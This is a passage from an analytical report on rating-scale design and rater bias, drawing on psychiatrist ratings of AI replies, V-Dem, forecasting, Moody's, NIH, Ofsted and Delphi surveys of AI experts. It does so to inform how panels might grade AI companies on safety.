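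Cautious raters are easier to identify than to change. Jin and Eckes describe central tendency bias as highly resistant to training. They also cite work in which an automated essay scorer reproduced the habits of the people whose marks it was trained on. A language model that learns from a cautious panel will therefore probably grade cautiously too.

### Criteria that call for judgement

Raters affect scores in ways other than caution and severity. Hoyt and Kerns (1999), in *Magnitude and Moderators of Bias in Observer Ratings*, reviewed 79 psychology studies that let them separate variation due to raters from other variation. On average, 37% of the variance in scores came from rater bias, which included differences in how raters interpreted the scale and how they judged the same people.

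Bias varied widely around the average. It was negligible when raters only had to record something explicit, such as how often a person did something, but substantial when they had to infer a quality. Training reduced the bias in these harder ratings but did not eliminate it.

Whether a company has published a whistleblowing policy is a nearly explicit criterion, but whether the policy would protect anyone has to be inferred. Wang and colleagues' two scorers disagreed on yes-or-no criteria, which shows that the format doesn't make a criterion explicit. However, the 37% includes differences in how severely raters mark, so it overstates the harm to a ranking when every rater marks every company.

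### When one rater's 4 is another's 2

An organiser who sees only a reliability figure can mistake differences in standards for carelessness. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI-written replies to invented messages about mental health. After practising together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists rated each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors. The intraclass correlation for a single rater ranged from .09 to .30 across the factors, which is very poor.

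The raters agreed least on whether the reply made clear what an AI cannot do. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, was −0.20. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4.

A difference in severity alone can make alpha negative, even when the raters don't put the replies in opposite orders. If one rater gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, alpha would be close to −1, although each rater would be perfectly consistent.

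Interviews with the psychiatrists revealed two standards. Psychiatrist C gave a high mark only if the reply included a reminder that it came from an AI and not from a professional. Psychiatrist A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and was not presented as therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement was principled, and that the average of the marks matches nobody's judgement.

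Correcting for C's severity would not have shown which replies were better on this factor. C also gave a 2 to 169 of the 190 replies that A did not mark as a 4, so adding two levels to C's marks would only close the gap between the averages. C gave the lowest marks for empathy but the highest on the two factors about harm. The paper states both that 5 is the best mark on every factor and that higher marks for harm mean more harm, so it is unclear whether C found the replies unusually safe or unusually dangerous. If 5 was the best mark, C was severe on empathy and lenient on harm, and a model with one severity for each rater would misrepresent C.

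Rewriting the criterion would probably have helped more. A and C could both record the fact of whether a reply states that it comes from an AI, then disagree openly about how much it should count. A panel whose members disagree about whether a company must publish its test results or only run the tests could split its criterion in the same way.

### Managers who know the people they rate

Unlike examiners, who rarely meet the people they mark, managers work every day with the people they rate. *The Determinants and Performance Effects of Managers' Performance Evaluation Biases* (Bol, 2011) studies how this contact affects ratings. A student thesis, *Empirie voor een theoretisch model over de effecten van functioneringsgesprekken* (Van der Beek, 2012), describes the setting of Bol's study as five branches of a Dutch financial firm in 2003 and 2004. The firm had just introduced a pay plan intended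 to tie bonuses more closely to performance.

Managers rated employees partly on objective measures and partly on their own judgement. Bol could therefore compare the spread of objective and subjective ratings within each group of employees, which the examiners' records don't allow. If the objective ratings varied widely and the subjective ones did not, the manager was probably compressing the subjective ratings. This comparison is imperfect because employees may really differ more in sales than in teamwork.

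Ratings were more compressed and more lenient when information was hard for managers to gather and when they had strong relationships with their employees. Shrinkage predicts that ratings will be more compressed when information is hard to gather, but it doesn't explain the leniency. Van der Beek suggests that managers with little information give high ratings because employees are less likely to contest them.

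Performance improved less after compressed ratings, but lenient ratings were followed by better performance, which Bol attributes to employees feeling fairly treated. These are correlations from one firm, so they can't establish that compression caused the weaker improvement.

Both of Bol's conditions are likely in AI governance, where the documents are long and experts often know people at the companies. Unlike managers, reviewers don't set bonuses, and a company may care less about its grade than an employee cares about pay. Still, if excellent work earns a B− and poor work earns a C+, the grades give a company little reason to spend money on improving.

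### How V-Dem compares country experts

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) has to combine ratings from people who know different countries and may use the same words differently. It has over 4,200 country experts, according to *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026). About five experts independently answer ordinal questions about each country in each year.

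V-Dem's statisticians assume that each expert perceives the true state of a country with some error, which is larger for some experts than for others. The expert then reports the level into which that perception falls, using their own thresholds between levels. These separate thresholds can represent an expert who avoids only the top level, whereas ω cannot, because it moves all of a rater's thresholds by the same factor.

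The statisticians can estimate the thresholds only if experts from different countries have rated some of the same things. Some experts therefore score several countries. Experts also score anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented cases. In a version for AI companies, every reviewer might read about a firm that tests each model before release but lets no outsider check the results. If Sato gives this firm a 3 and Novak gives it a 2, they have the same evidence, so they must be using the scale differently. A 2 from Novak for a real company may then mean the same as a 3 from Sato.

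V-Dem's *Methodology* explains that the estimates of reliability and scale use determine how much each expert's answers count. This weighting is sensible when most experts are roughly right. But an outlier may be the best rater, as Wu warned, and with five experts it is hard to tell whether that is the case. With each estimate, V-Dem also publishes a credible region, a range showing how uncertain the estimate is.

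### Seven reviewers and nine companies

In a panel of seven reviewers and nine companies, about the size of the one behind the *AI Safety Index*, every reviewer can mark every company, which is an advantage over V-Dem and the German examiners. But such a panel produces few marks, only 63 if each reviewer gives each company one overall grade.

On a five-level scale, a model like V-Dem's would have 28 thresholds, nine company scores and seven reliabilities. Fixing the zero point and the unit of the scale would leave 42 numbers to estimate from those 63 marks. Jin and Wang's model would still have 24 to estimate. An analyst could get an answer by making strong assumptions about how reviewers usually behave, but the answer would then depend largely on those assumptions.

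Even simply comparing the spread of two reviewers' marks would reveal little. If their marks correlate at .65 and each has marked nine companies, one standard deviation must be about 1.9 times the other for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Only two of the 153 pairs among the 18 German examiners differed by that much, and no pair in the group of 12 did.

If the reviewers also marked six criteria, each reviewer would give 54 marks, and a ratio of about 1.2 would be enough. This assumes the six marks for a company are independent evidence, which the halo effect makes doubtful. The organiser could pool marks from several editions of the scorecard if the reviewers and criteria stayed the same.

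Vignettes are the part of V-Dem's method that would be most useful to a small panel. Rating vignettes about three or four invented companies would take each reviewer perhaps an hour. Because the organiser writes them to fit particular anchors, they could reveal a habit shared by the whole panel, which ω cannot do. If a vignette meets every condition for an A and all seven reviewers give it a B, either the reviewers are avoiding the top grade or the anchor is badly worded.

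Unlike a vignette, however, a real company's documents have many gaps. Reviewers who move their marks towards the middle when evidence is missing might grade the vignettes perfectly and still give every real company a C. The organiser could test for this by writing two versions of the same vignette, one with most of the evidence removed, and comparing the marks.

The panel could also publish its uncertainty without fitting any model. If the seven marks for a company have a standard deviation of 0.75, the usual 95% interval extends about 0.7 of a grade on either side of the average. For a company with an average of 2.3, the panel would publish a range of 1.6 to 3.0, or roughly C− to B.

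## Rating systems that changed their number of levels

When an organisation changes the number of levels it uses to grade real cases, it tends to change its criteria and procedures at the same time, so researchers can't attribute the results to the number of levels alone. Forecasting records avoid this problem because researchers can round the same forecasts to fewer levels afterwards and measure how much accuracy is lost.

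### Forecasts rounded to fewer levels

US intelligence analysts usually express probability in phrases such as "likely", on the grounds that world politics is too complex for finer estimates. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) tested this claim on 888,328 forecasts from a 2011–2015 tournament. The 1,832 participants estimated the probability of events such as North Korea detonating a nuclear bomb by a certain date, using any whole percentage from 0 to 100 (101 levels). The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of a wider band and calculated how much this worsened its Brier score.

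The table gives the average increase in error. Superforecasters are the top 2% of performers in each year.

| Forecasters | 2 levels | 3 levels | 7 equal levels | 7 levels, narrow at the ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 15% | 6% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Trained, working in groups | 49% | 18% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Superforecasters | 562% | 236% | 40% | 6% |
| Everyone | 31% | 12% | 2% | 0.7% |

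The superforecasters' percentage losses look large partly because their errors were tiny to begin with. Someone who gives a 2% chance to an event that doesn't happen has a squared error of 0.0004. Rounding to seven equal levels turns the 2% into 7%, which is still a good forecast, but the squared error rises about 13-fold, to 0.005. On the median question, the superforecasters' loss with seven equal levels was 10%, not 40%.

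The last two columns of the table have the same number of levels but place them differently. The official US guidelines reserve the lowest level for chances of about 5% or less and the highest for 95% or more, and this placement alone cut the superforecasters' average loss from 40% to 6%. Nearly a fifth of the forecasts were exactly 0 or 100%, so many of them fall in the narrow levels. An organiser deciding how to grade AI companies should probably think about where to place the levels before how many to have.

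Friedman and colleagues also looked for the number of levels at which they could no longer detect a loss of accuracy. This threshold averaged 6.1 levels across questions and 11.3 across individual superforecasters. Using a regression, they estimated a threshold of about 3.6 for a man of average age and accuracy who was not a superforecaster. These thresholds are lower bounds because a small loss is harder to detect in a short record, which is partly why people who answered more questions had higher thresholds. An hour of training in probability raised the threshold by about 0.6 of a level, while education and numeracy made no clear difference.

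Rounding everyone's most extreme forecasts to seven equal levels reduced the error on the median question by 0.5%, though it raised the average error by 3.4%. Some people had been overconfident, and the coarser scale made their forecasts less extreme.

Graders of AI companies are probably more like the ordinary forecasters than the superforecasters, because they never learn which of their grades were right. The study rounded answers after people gave them, so it can't show how people would have answered with only seven choices. It also scored each forecast separately, so it doesn't show whether averaging several raters would recover some of the accuracy lost to rounding.

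### Moody's finer bond grades

Moody's, a credit rating agency, grades bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Until 1982 its scale had nine levels, from Aaa down to C. It then split each of the five grades from Aa to B into three, adding a 1, 2 or 3 to mark the upper, middle or lower part of the grade. This raised the number of levels to 19. Liu, Seyyed and Smith (1999), in *The Independent Impact of Credit Rating Changes*, date the change to 26 April 1982 and call it the first refinement in the agency's 73 years of rating.

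Moody's switch to finer bond grades is the cleanest of the real changes. Kliger and Sarig (2000) point out in *The Information Value of Bond Ratings* that Moody's regraded all its bonds at once, without warning, and that the borrowers' own risks had not changed. If prices moved, investors must have been reacting to the finer grades.

When a company's finer grade was better than investors had expected, its debt rose in value and its shares fell, while the value of the whole company stayed the same. Option prices also implied that investors expected smaller swings in the share price.

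Good news about a company's bonds can hurt its shareholders. Suppose a company owes 80 and will be worth either 60 or 140 next year, with equal chances. Lenders will get 60 or 80, an average of 70, and shareholders will get nothing or 60, an average of 30. If investors learn that the company will instead be worth 90 or 110, lenders can count on the full 80, and the shareholders' average drops to 20. The company's average value is 100 in both cases. Kliger and Sarig's results fit this pattern, which suggests that investors took the finer grades as information about risk.

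Liu and colleagues likewise found a significant change in the yields of bonds that Moody's had downgraded in the refinement. Both results show that investors believed the finer grades, but not that the grades were right. Investors had some reason to believe them, because Moody's analysts see confidential company information and can check old grades against defaults. A panel that reads public documents has neither advantage. Its organiser could still collect grades with pluses and minuses and check whether they predict a second panel's grades better than whole grades do.

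### From 41 levels to nine at the NIH

In 2009 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, cut its scale for scoring grant applications from 41 levels to 9. Reviewers had given scores from 1.0, the best, to 5.0 in steps of 0.1. NIH averaged the scores and multiplied by 100, so an average of 2.53 became 253. Reviewers now give whole numbers from 1 to 9, and NIH multiplies the average by 10.

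NIH's *Improving Scoring & Transparency Scale* justifies the change to nine levels with research in which reliability fell, or stopped rising, beyond nine. It also argues that a score like 253 looked more precise than it was. NIH's *Scoring System and Procedure* (2009) says that NIH also wanted reviewers to use the full range. NIH first planned seven levels but chose nine to give reviewers enough room. It expected more ties and accepted them, because a tie meant that merit alone could not separate two applications and officials should decide on other grounds.

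The expected ties appeared, along with heavy clustering near the good end of the scale. The NIH Center for Scientific Review's *A Pilot Study of Half-Point Increments in Scoring* describes large numbers of final scores between 20 and 40, with many ties at exactly 20 and 30. In the worst-affected panels, reviewers often gave every competitive application a 1 or a 2. The Center suspects that tight budgets contribute, because a reviewer who wants an application to have a chance of funding can't easily give it a 4, even if a 4 would be fair.

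NIH's procedure may also produce ties. Three assigned reviewers read an application closely and, after a discussion, set a range of scores for the whole panel. If all three give a 2, most of the other panel members will probably do the same, and the average will be at or very near 2.0.

It is hard to say how much of this the shorter scale caused, because in May 2009 NIH also introduced separate scores for each criterion, structured critique forms and revised criteria, and began reviewing new investigators' applications together.

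In 2016 NIH tested restoring some of the levels. Reviewers in 39 panels gave their official whole-number scores to 1,371 applications and could then move each score by half a point on an unofficial sheet. NIH staff have interpreted the results in two ways. Nakamura, Rubinstein and colleagues report in *Testing of 2 Application Ranking Approaches at the National Institutes of Health* that the half-point option halved the number of ties and that 72% of the reviewers surveyed wanted to adopt it. The Center calls the effect minimal because new peaks formed near 25 and 35 and the two sets of scores ranked applications almost identically, with correlations of at least .90 in every panel.

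The similar rankings are weaker evidence against half points than they seem, because no reviewer could move more than half a point from a score already given, so the rankings were bound to resemble each other. But breaking a tie is only useful if the applications really differ, and the pilot had no way to check that. In a second test, Nakamura and colleagues had reviewers in 32 panels rank their ten best applications, and found that they generally agreed on the best two or three but disagreed more about the rest. This hints that extra levels might help at the very top but do little below it except record reviewers' disagreement in finer steps.

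In August 2026, NIH proposed reporting even fewer levels (*Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes*, 2026). Reviewers would still score from 1 to 9, but applicants and NIH's funding staff would see only one of three categories: "most competitive" for the top quarter, "competitive" for the next quarter and "not discussed" for the rest. NIH argues that scores separate applications imperfectly. In *Your Feedback Wanted on Proposed Changes to Reporting Peer Review Outcomes* (2026), it adds that the categories should be wide enough to avoid artificial funding cut-offs.

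Marcum (2026), in *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review*, objects that an applicant who narrowly missed funding would get the same label as one who needs to start again. Marcum also expects staff without the scores to build undocumented "shadow rankings" from the written critiques. The American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS, 2026) opposes the change in its comments to NIH.

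NIH is right that an application with a score of 20 may be no better than one with 21. But categories would still separate similar applications, since those at the 25th and 26th percentiles would get different labels, while those at the 26th and 50th would get the same one. Publishing each score with a range around it would show the uncertainty without adding a new cutoff, and staff wouldn't need shadow rankings.

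### Report cards for English schools

Ofsted, which inspects schools in England, used to give each school one overall grade on a four-level scale: "outstanding", "good", "requires improvement" or "inadequate". It stopped giving state schools an overall grade in 2024. In November 2025 it introduced report cards, in which inspectors grade six core areas separately on a five-level scale: "exceptional", "strong standard", "expected standard", "needs attention" or "urgent improvement".

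The death of a headteacher, Ruth Perry, prompted the reform, and Ofsted also promised parents "more granularity and nuance". In a YouGov poll, almost seven in ten parents preferred the new cards. Ofsted softened some of the labels before the launch. According to Schools Week's *Ofsted report cards*, people found the planned lowest grade, "causing concern", too harsh and the planned middle grade, "secure", confusing.

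The new scale has a midpoint, and critics soon accused inspectors of using it to avoid harder judgements. In *First report cards show Ofsted still requires improvement*, Scott, a retired headteacher, counted 659 grades at the first 100 schools. Inspectors gave "expected standard", the midpoint, 56% of the time, "strong standard" 35%, "needs attention" 5% and "exceptional" 4%. Scott argues that an odd number of levels lets inspectors play safe.

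These figures don't establish central tendency bias. The 100 schools had volunteered, so few were likely to be bad, and Ofsted describes "expected standard" as a high bar that many schools could meet. *Ofsted publishes first school report cards* (Chantler-Hicks) notes that Ofsted had also predicted that the middle three grades would be the most common. Once routine inspections began, inspectors gave grades below the midpoint more often. *Alarm over 'generic' wording in 12 Ofsted report cards* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026) reports that 11 of the first 31 schools had at least one "needs attention", and that inspectors gave 23 of these grades in all, about one in nine of the grades awarded. The top grade remained rare, with only one of the 31 schools receiving it in any area. That could reflect a demanding definition of the grade or a reluctance to use the end of the scale.

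The halo effect is a more serious worry. Tes' *Revealed* (2026) reports that inspectors found both strengths and weaknesses at just 5% of schools. If a school's grades were independent and occurred at the rates Scott found among the volunteers, about a quarter of schools would have both, counting "strong standard" and above as a strength and anything below "expected standard" as a weakness. The grades within each school are clearly correlated. This doesn't prove a halo effect, because good leadership may really improve everything a school does, but it means that six grades give parents much less than six times the information in one.

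More levels also need more explanation. Lyons, in *Our game of guess the Ofsted grade was more baffling*, describes a school whose inspectors praised its leaders and governors and reported no fault in them, yet graded leadership only "expected standard". Lyons, a former inspector, couldn't tell what separated "strong" from "expected". At a school in Hastings, inspectors said pupils behaved well but gave "needs attention" for attendance and behaviour because attendance was low. A scorecard that puts two things under one grade will hide differences between them, however many levels it has.

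There is little evidence on whether inspectors grade consistently. In a survey that Ofsted published a year after the new inspections began, 81% of inspected schools, nurseries and colleges agreed that the report card described their pupils' or learners' experience accurately, but this doesn't show that a second inspection team would give the same grades. Chantler-Hicks (2026), in *What can we learn from the first year of Ofsted report cards?*, reports that across more than 3,000 inspections, schools with more disadvantaged pupils were more likely to get low grades for achievement and for attendance and behaviour. Ofsted (2026) also graded 41% of secondary schools in the North West below the expected standard for achievement, over three times the rate in London. Either pattern could come from real differences between schools, from inspectors' habits or from criteria that make too little allowance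 for circumstances. Having two teams independently inspect the same sample of schools would at least measure how much of the variation comes from inspectors.

Parents also cannot easily compare the new grades with the old. Steve Rollett of the Confederation of School Trusts, quoted by Tes, warned that schools expecting a "good" might now get one or more "needs attention" grades. An organiser who changes the scale of an AI scorecard should regrade the previous year's evidence on the new scale, or readers will mistake the new scale for a change in the companies.

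### How grade boundaries shape effort

A scale also affects how hard the rated organisations try. Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010) proved in *Grading exams* that when students care mainly about their class rank and differ widely in ability, coarse grades motivate them better than exact scores.

Two invented companies, Alder and Hazel, show why. Alder scores between 80 and 100 if it makes an effort and between 65 and 80 if it doesn't. Hazel scores between 50 and 65 with effort and between 35 and 50 without. Every score within a range is equally likely. Each company gains 1 if it ranks above the other, loses 1 if below and gets 0 for a tie.

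If a panel publishes exact scores, Alder always wins and neither company has a reason to try. Suppose the panel instead gives an A for scores of 90 or more, a B for scores from 50 up to 90, and a C for scores below 50. The table shows what each company gains from making an effort when the other does too, before subtracting the cost of that effort.

| What the panel publishes | Alder's gain | Hazel's gain |
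|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 0 | 0 |
| Grades, with an A from 90 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Grades, with an A from 80 | 1 | 0 |

If an A starts at 90 and both companies try, Alder has an even chance of getting one, and otherwise both get a B and tie. If only Alder coasted, they would be certain to tie. If only Hazel coasted, it would get a C and be certain to lose. Both companies will try if the cost of effort is below 0.5.

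Lowering the boundary to 80 lets Alder be sure of an A, so Hazel can't catch up and has no reason to try. Alder can then work less and still win. Dubey and Geanakoplos conclude more generally that the best scheme gives fewer As than there are top students. They also prove that if students' scores are independent, fixed standards motivate better than grading on a curve, which is how NIH's proposed "most competitive" quarter would work.

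The argument depends on how much companies care about rank. If Alder and Hazel were closely matched, exact scores would give both a reason to try. A company that wants to prevent accidents has a reason to try whatever the scale. Customers or regulators may also respond to a company's own score and ignore its rivals' scores.

The position of the boundary between grades also affects which companies benefit most from a small improvement. Suppose seven graders, each with an independent error of 0.7, mark companies from 0 to 4, and the panel publishes the whole grade nearest their average. If a company that deserves a 2.4 improves by 0.1, its chance of getting a 3 rises from 35% to 50%. The same improvement raises the chance for a company that deserves a 2.0 from 3% to only 7%. If each company has one safety engineer to spare, the first has much more reason to assign that engineer to work that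 the panel grades.

Publishing pluses and minuses would reward both companies, but would also give them more to argue about. If a new seven-member panel regraded companies that had not changed, about 30% would get a different whole grade, and about two-thirds would get a different grade if the scale used steps of a third of a grade. Companies that moved down would complain, with some justification, and companies that moved up would claim progress they had not made.

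### Small gains just over the line

When a lot depended on a boundary, carmakers adjusted their cars' ratings precisely enough to land on the favourable side of it. The US tax on cars with poor fuel economy rises in steps. A maker owes $1,000 on a car rated at 22.4 miles per gallon and nothing on one rated at 22.5, though the difference over 12,000 miles is less than two and a half gallons of fuel. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car Notches*, found that ratings bunched just on the favourable side of such steps, with too few cars just short of them.

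AI companies have less reason and less ability to aim so exactly, because a safety grade carries no tax and a panel's judgement is harder to predict than a fuel test. Published anchors make aiming easier, though. When inspectors graded 12 English schools "strong standard" or better in every area, all 12 report cards contained the same 71-word passage of advice, and Ofsted explained that advice to such schools leans heavily on the criteria for "exceptional". Schools that follow it will work towards the wording of the next grade, which is useful if that wording describes better teaching but much less so if a school can meet it with paperwork.

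Publishing a document is usually the easiest way for an AI company to reach a higher grade. If a B requires a published whistleblowing policy, a company just short of a B can write one in a week, even if nobody there would dare to use it. An anchor that requires evidence of use, such as the number of reports received and what followed, is harder to meet with a document alone. With fewer than a dozen companies, an organiser will never see bunching in the grades, but can check whether policies appear shortly before each year's deadline and match the anchors almost word for word.

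## Surveys of AI experts: agreement, harm and responsibility

Surveys of AI experts usually ask about risks, safety measures or broad groups such as "AI developers", so no single company gains or loses from an answer. This gives experts one less reason to stay near the middle of the scale. In three surveys conducted between 2023 and 2025, experts used the ends of the scales freely. Some published results still fall near the middle, often because averaging conceals wide uncertainty or open disagreement.

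### A three-round study of 24 risks

The largest of these surveys used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of the panel's answers, and then answer again. *Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision* (2014) traces the method to a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force that estimated how many bombs it would take to cause a given amount of damage. The experts stay anonymous to one another, which stops the most senior one from setting the answer in the first round. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends the method but warns that it can establish only that experts agree a measure works, not that the measure actually works.

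*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries from September to November 2025, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

Experts rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 industries were to each risk, and how responsible each kind of actor was for addressing it. These questions had five levels, from "not at all" to "extremely vulnerable" or "primarily responsible", and a separate "don't know" option. The researchers used a different format for the severity of harm.

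### Probability spread over five levels of harm

The harm scale also had five levels, each with anchors for ten kinds of harm. The table shows the anchors for two of those kinds.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
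| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

Experts divided 100 percentage points among the five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. The next table shows the panel's averages for the five risks with the highest means, assuming that governments and companies take no extra measures against AI risks. "Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception or weapons design that could let an AI system cause mass harm, and "competitive dynamics" means racing to release systems before they are safe.

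| Risk | Mean severity of harm | Probability of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

Experts gave dangerous capabilities more than a one-in-five likelihood of causing a catastrophe, but the mean rating alone makes these capabilities look like a middling risk, no worse than the others. False information has almost the same mean but a much lower likelihood of catastrophe. That difference in likelihood is probably real, since it is about two and a half times its standard error if we treat the two groups of raters as separate. The difference between dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics could easily be due to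 chance.

Two experts can have the same mean rating but expect very different losses. Suppose a hypothetical expert, Marsh, assigns a 50% probability to "substantial" harm and 50% to "severe". Another, Ito, assigns 20% to "minor", 30% each to "substantial" and "severe", and 20% to "catastrophic". Both have a mean of 3.5, and either might have answered 3 or 4 if forced to pick one level. If the four levels from "minor" up stand for losses of $100,000, $10 million, $1 billion and $100 billion, Marsh expects a loss of about $0.5 billion and Ito about $20 billion, 40 times as much. Each level covers losses roughly 100 times larger than the one below, so almost all of the expected loss comes from the highest level that an expert considers possible.

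This format can inflate the estimated chance of catastrophe. A rater who would use the midpoint of an ordinary scale to mean "cannot tell" may split the points evenly across the five levels, which puts 20% on catastrophe. If half of a panel did this and the other half put nothing on catastrophe, the average would be 10%, the figure that 18 of the 24 risks reached. Splitting the top level in two would increase the inflation, because an even split over six levels would put a third of the points on the two catastrophe levels.

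Saeri and colleagues report that their figures are within a factor of ten of those from forecasting platforms, which is too loose a match to rule out such an effect. They also concede that experts may be less well calibrated than forecasters. Their data are public, so an analyst could count how many experts gave each level exactly 20%. Asking for the probability of catastrophe as a separate question would be a better test, because experts would not have to divide their answer among five levels.

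The anchors also cause some problems. The researchers raised the lower limit of "catastrophic" after pilot testing and left a gap, so a loss of $50 billion falls between "severe" and "catastrophic". "Severe" physical harm covers everything from about a hundred deaths to a million. None of the ten kinds of harm included harm to AI systems, so when experts had to rate risks to AI welfare, several said their answers reflected confusion about the question. The researchers left those ratings out of the main charts.

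An average probability of 20% can also hide disagreement, because some experts may have given much higher probabilities and others much lower ones. Saeri and colleagues say that experts differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe, but the study's public charts could mislead readers about this. MIT's *Delphi findings* page describes its bars as the percentage of experts who "chose Catastrophic", as if each expert had picked one level instead of assigning probabilities to the levels.

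### How the scale affects consensus

The researchers reported where experts reached consensus on vulnerability and responsibility, but they give three versions of the rule for consensus. All three require at least 90% of ratings to fall within one level of the median. The version in the methods section also requires more than 60% to fall exactly on the median, while the version in a supplement requires more than 50%. The chart captions include only the 90% requirement.

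Like percentage agreement, consensus under such a rule is harder to reach on a scale with more levels. If raters answered at random and used every level equally, 60% of ratings on a five-level scale would fall within one level of the median, provided the median was not at either end. The figure would be 43% for seven levels and 27% for 11. On a three-level scale with a median of 2, it would be 100%, so even random answers would pass the 90% test. With five levels and at least 34 raters, random answers would almost never pass, so the choice of scale does not explain the consensus that Saeri and colleagues found.

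When consensus is defined as the share of ratings within one level of the median, adding levels to the scale makes consensus look weaker even if opinions have not changed. Suppose experts' opinions centre on the midpoint of a five-level scale, with a standard deviation of 0.8 of a level. About 94% of their ratings will fall within one level of the median. If they express the same opinions on a seven-level scale covering the same range, only 79% will, and on an 11-level scale only 55%.

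Other Delphi studies use looser rules. *Towards an Understanding of Developer Experience-Driven Transparency in Software Ecosystems* (2025) required a standard deviation of at most 1.5 and an interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the ratings) of at most 1. Random ratings on five levels have a standard deviation of 1.41, and a panel split evenly between 1 and 4 has a standard deviation of 1.5, so both meet the first condition. Only the interquartile range condition excludes them.

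Saeri and colleagues found that experts reached consensus 81% of the time when the median rating of an actor's vulnerability was 5, the top of the scale, compared with 14% when it was 3, the midpoint. The researchers conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable, but part of the difference comes from the scale. Experts who think an actor is even more vulnerable than a 5 can only give a 5, so the ratings capture only disagreement below that point.

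The table gives the largest standard deviation in expert opinion that still passes each version of the rule. It assumes that opinions follow a normal distribution centred on a 5 or a 3, and that each expert gives the nearest available level.

| Rule | Opinions centred on 5 | Opinions centred on 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% within one level of the median | 1.17 | 0.91 |
| The same, and over 50% on the median | 1.17 | 0.74 |
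| The same, and over 60% on the median | 1.17 | 0.59 |

A panel whose ratings have a standard deviation of 1 would therefore reach consensus about an extremely vulnerable actor but not about a moderately vulnerable one, even though the experts disagree equally about both. Requiring a majority of experts to choose the median rating makes this difference larger, because a median of 5 already means that at least half of them gave a 5.

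The low rate of consensus at the midpoint is still useful evidence about central tendency bias. If experts were choosing the midpoint to be safe, their ratings would cluster at 3 and consensus would be common there. Under the version of the rule used in the charts, a median of 3 without consensus means that more than one in ten experts gave a 1 or a 5. Most medians of 3 in this study therefore come from panels whose members disagreed, some of them strongly.

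Experts may also have given middling ratings of responsibility because the question combined three things: whether an actor ought to lead efforts against a risk, whether it had the skills and resources to do so, and how far it caused the harm. A careful expert might give a 3 to a cloud company that had the resources to prevent a harm but did little to cause it. The label for a 5, "primarily responsible", adds to the confusion because it suggests that only one actor can earn that rating for each risk, yet developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies both received medians of 4 or 5 for most risks.

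### Learning or conformity between rounds

Panellists in a Delphi study tend to move towards a consensus. They may learn from each other's arguments, which is a good reason to change an answer, or they may simply dislike being the odd one out. Some versions of the method require conformity, so agreement in them mostly shows that panellists followed the instructions. *Modelling consensus building in Delphi practices for participated transport planning* (2015) describes one in which panellists must align their opinions with the middle half of the previous round's answers.

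Saeri and colleagues gave no such instruction. They showed experts histograms of the ratings and the anonymous written reasons, in at least some cases with an AI-generated summary above the reasons. Experts could then revise their answers. Saeri and colleagues argue that this process reduces conformity and the influence of status. Anonymity does remove the influence of status, but experts can still see from a histogram where the majority stands.

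The researchers did not compare the spread of ratings between rounds in their results, so we cannot tell how far experts converged, or why. The written comments show that some resisted converging. One expert complained that others failed to appreciate how often users provoke toxic content, and another was surprised that so few saw a high risk to the arts. The researchers picked these excerpts partly because they were distinctive, so the excerpts do not show how common such resistance was.

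Even a clear fall in the spread would be hard to interpret. Suppose 50 experts make independent errors of similar size about a factual question, such as how exposed hospitals are to fraud. After the first round, each expert's best estimate is roughly the panel's average, whether or not they read anyone's reasons. If they all adopted that average, the spread would vanish and the panel would pass any consensus test, but its average would be no more accurate. The first round therefore better measures how much the experts agree independently.

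The same reasoning doesn't apply to responsibility. Saeri and colleagues regard disagreements about vulnerability as largely factual and those about responsibility as largely moral. One expert compared AI developers to knife makers, who should not be blamed for stabbings, while another argued that cloud companies control which bias-detection tools their customers can afford. Learning that 60% of colleagues disagree is weak evidence that either expert is wrong. If ratings of responsibility converged as much as ratings of vulnerability without new arguments from experts, conformity would be the more likely explanation.

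An organiser could separate the two by showing half of the panel only the histograms and the other half only the reasons. Comparisons between rounds should include only the experts who completed all three, because otherwise the departure of a few dissenters would look like convergence. Saeri and colleagues also pre-filled experts' earlier answers in later rounds, so an unchanged rating may mean that the expert reconsidered and kept it, or that they moved on without reconsidering.

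### Answers near the top of the scale

When surveys ask AI experts about safety measures instead of risks, the usual problem is a ceiling effect. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett and colleagues (2023) asked 51 experts whether leading AI companies should adopt each of 50 practices. The scale had five levels, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with "neither agree nor disagree" at the midpoint. "I don't know" was a separate option.

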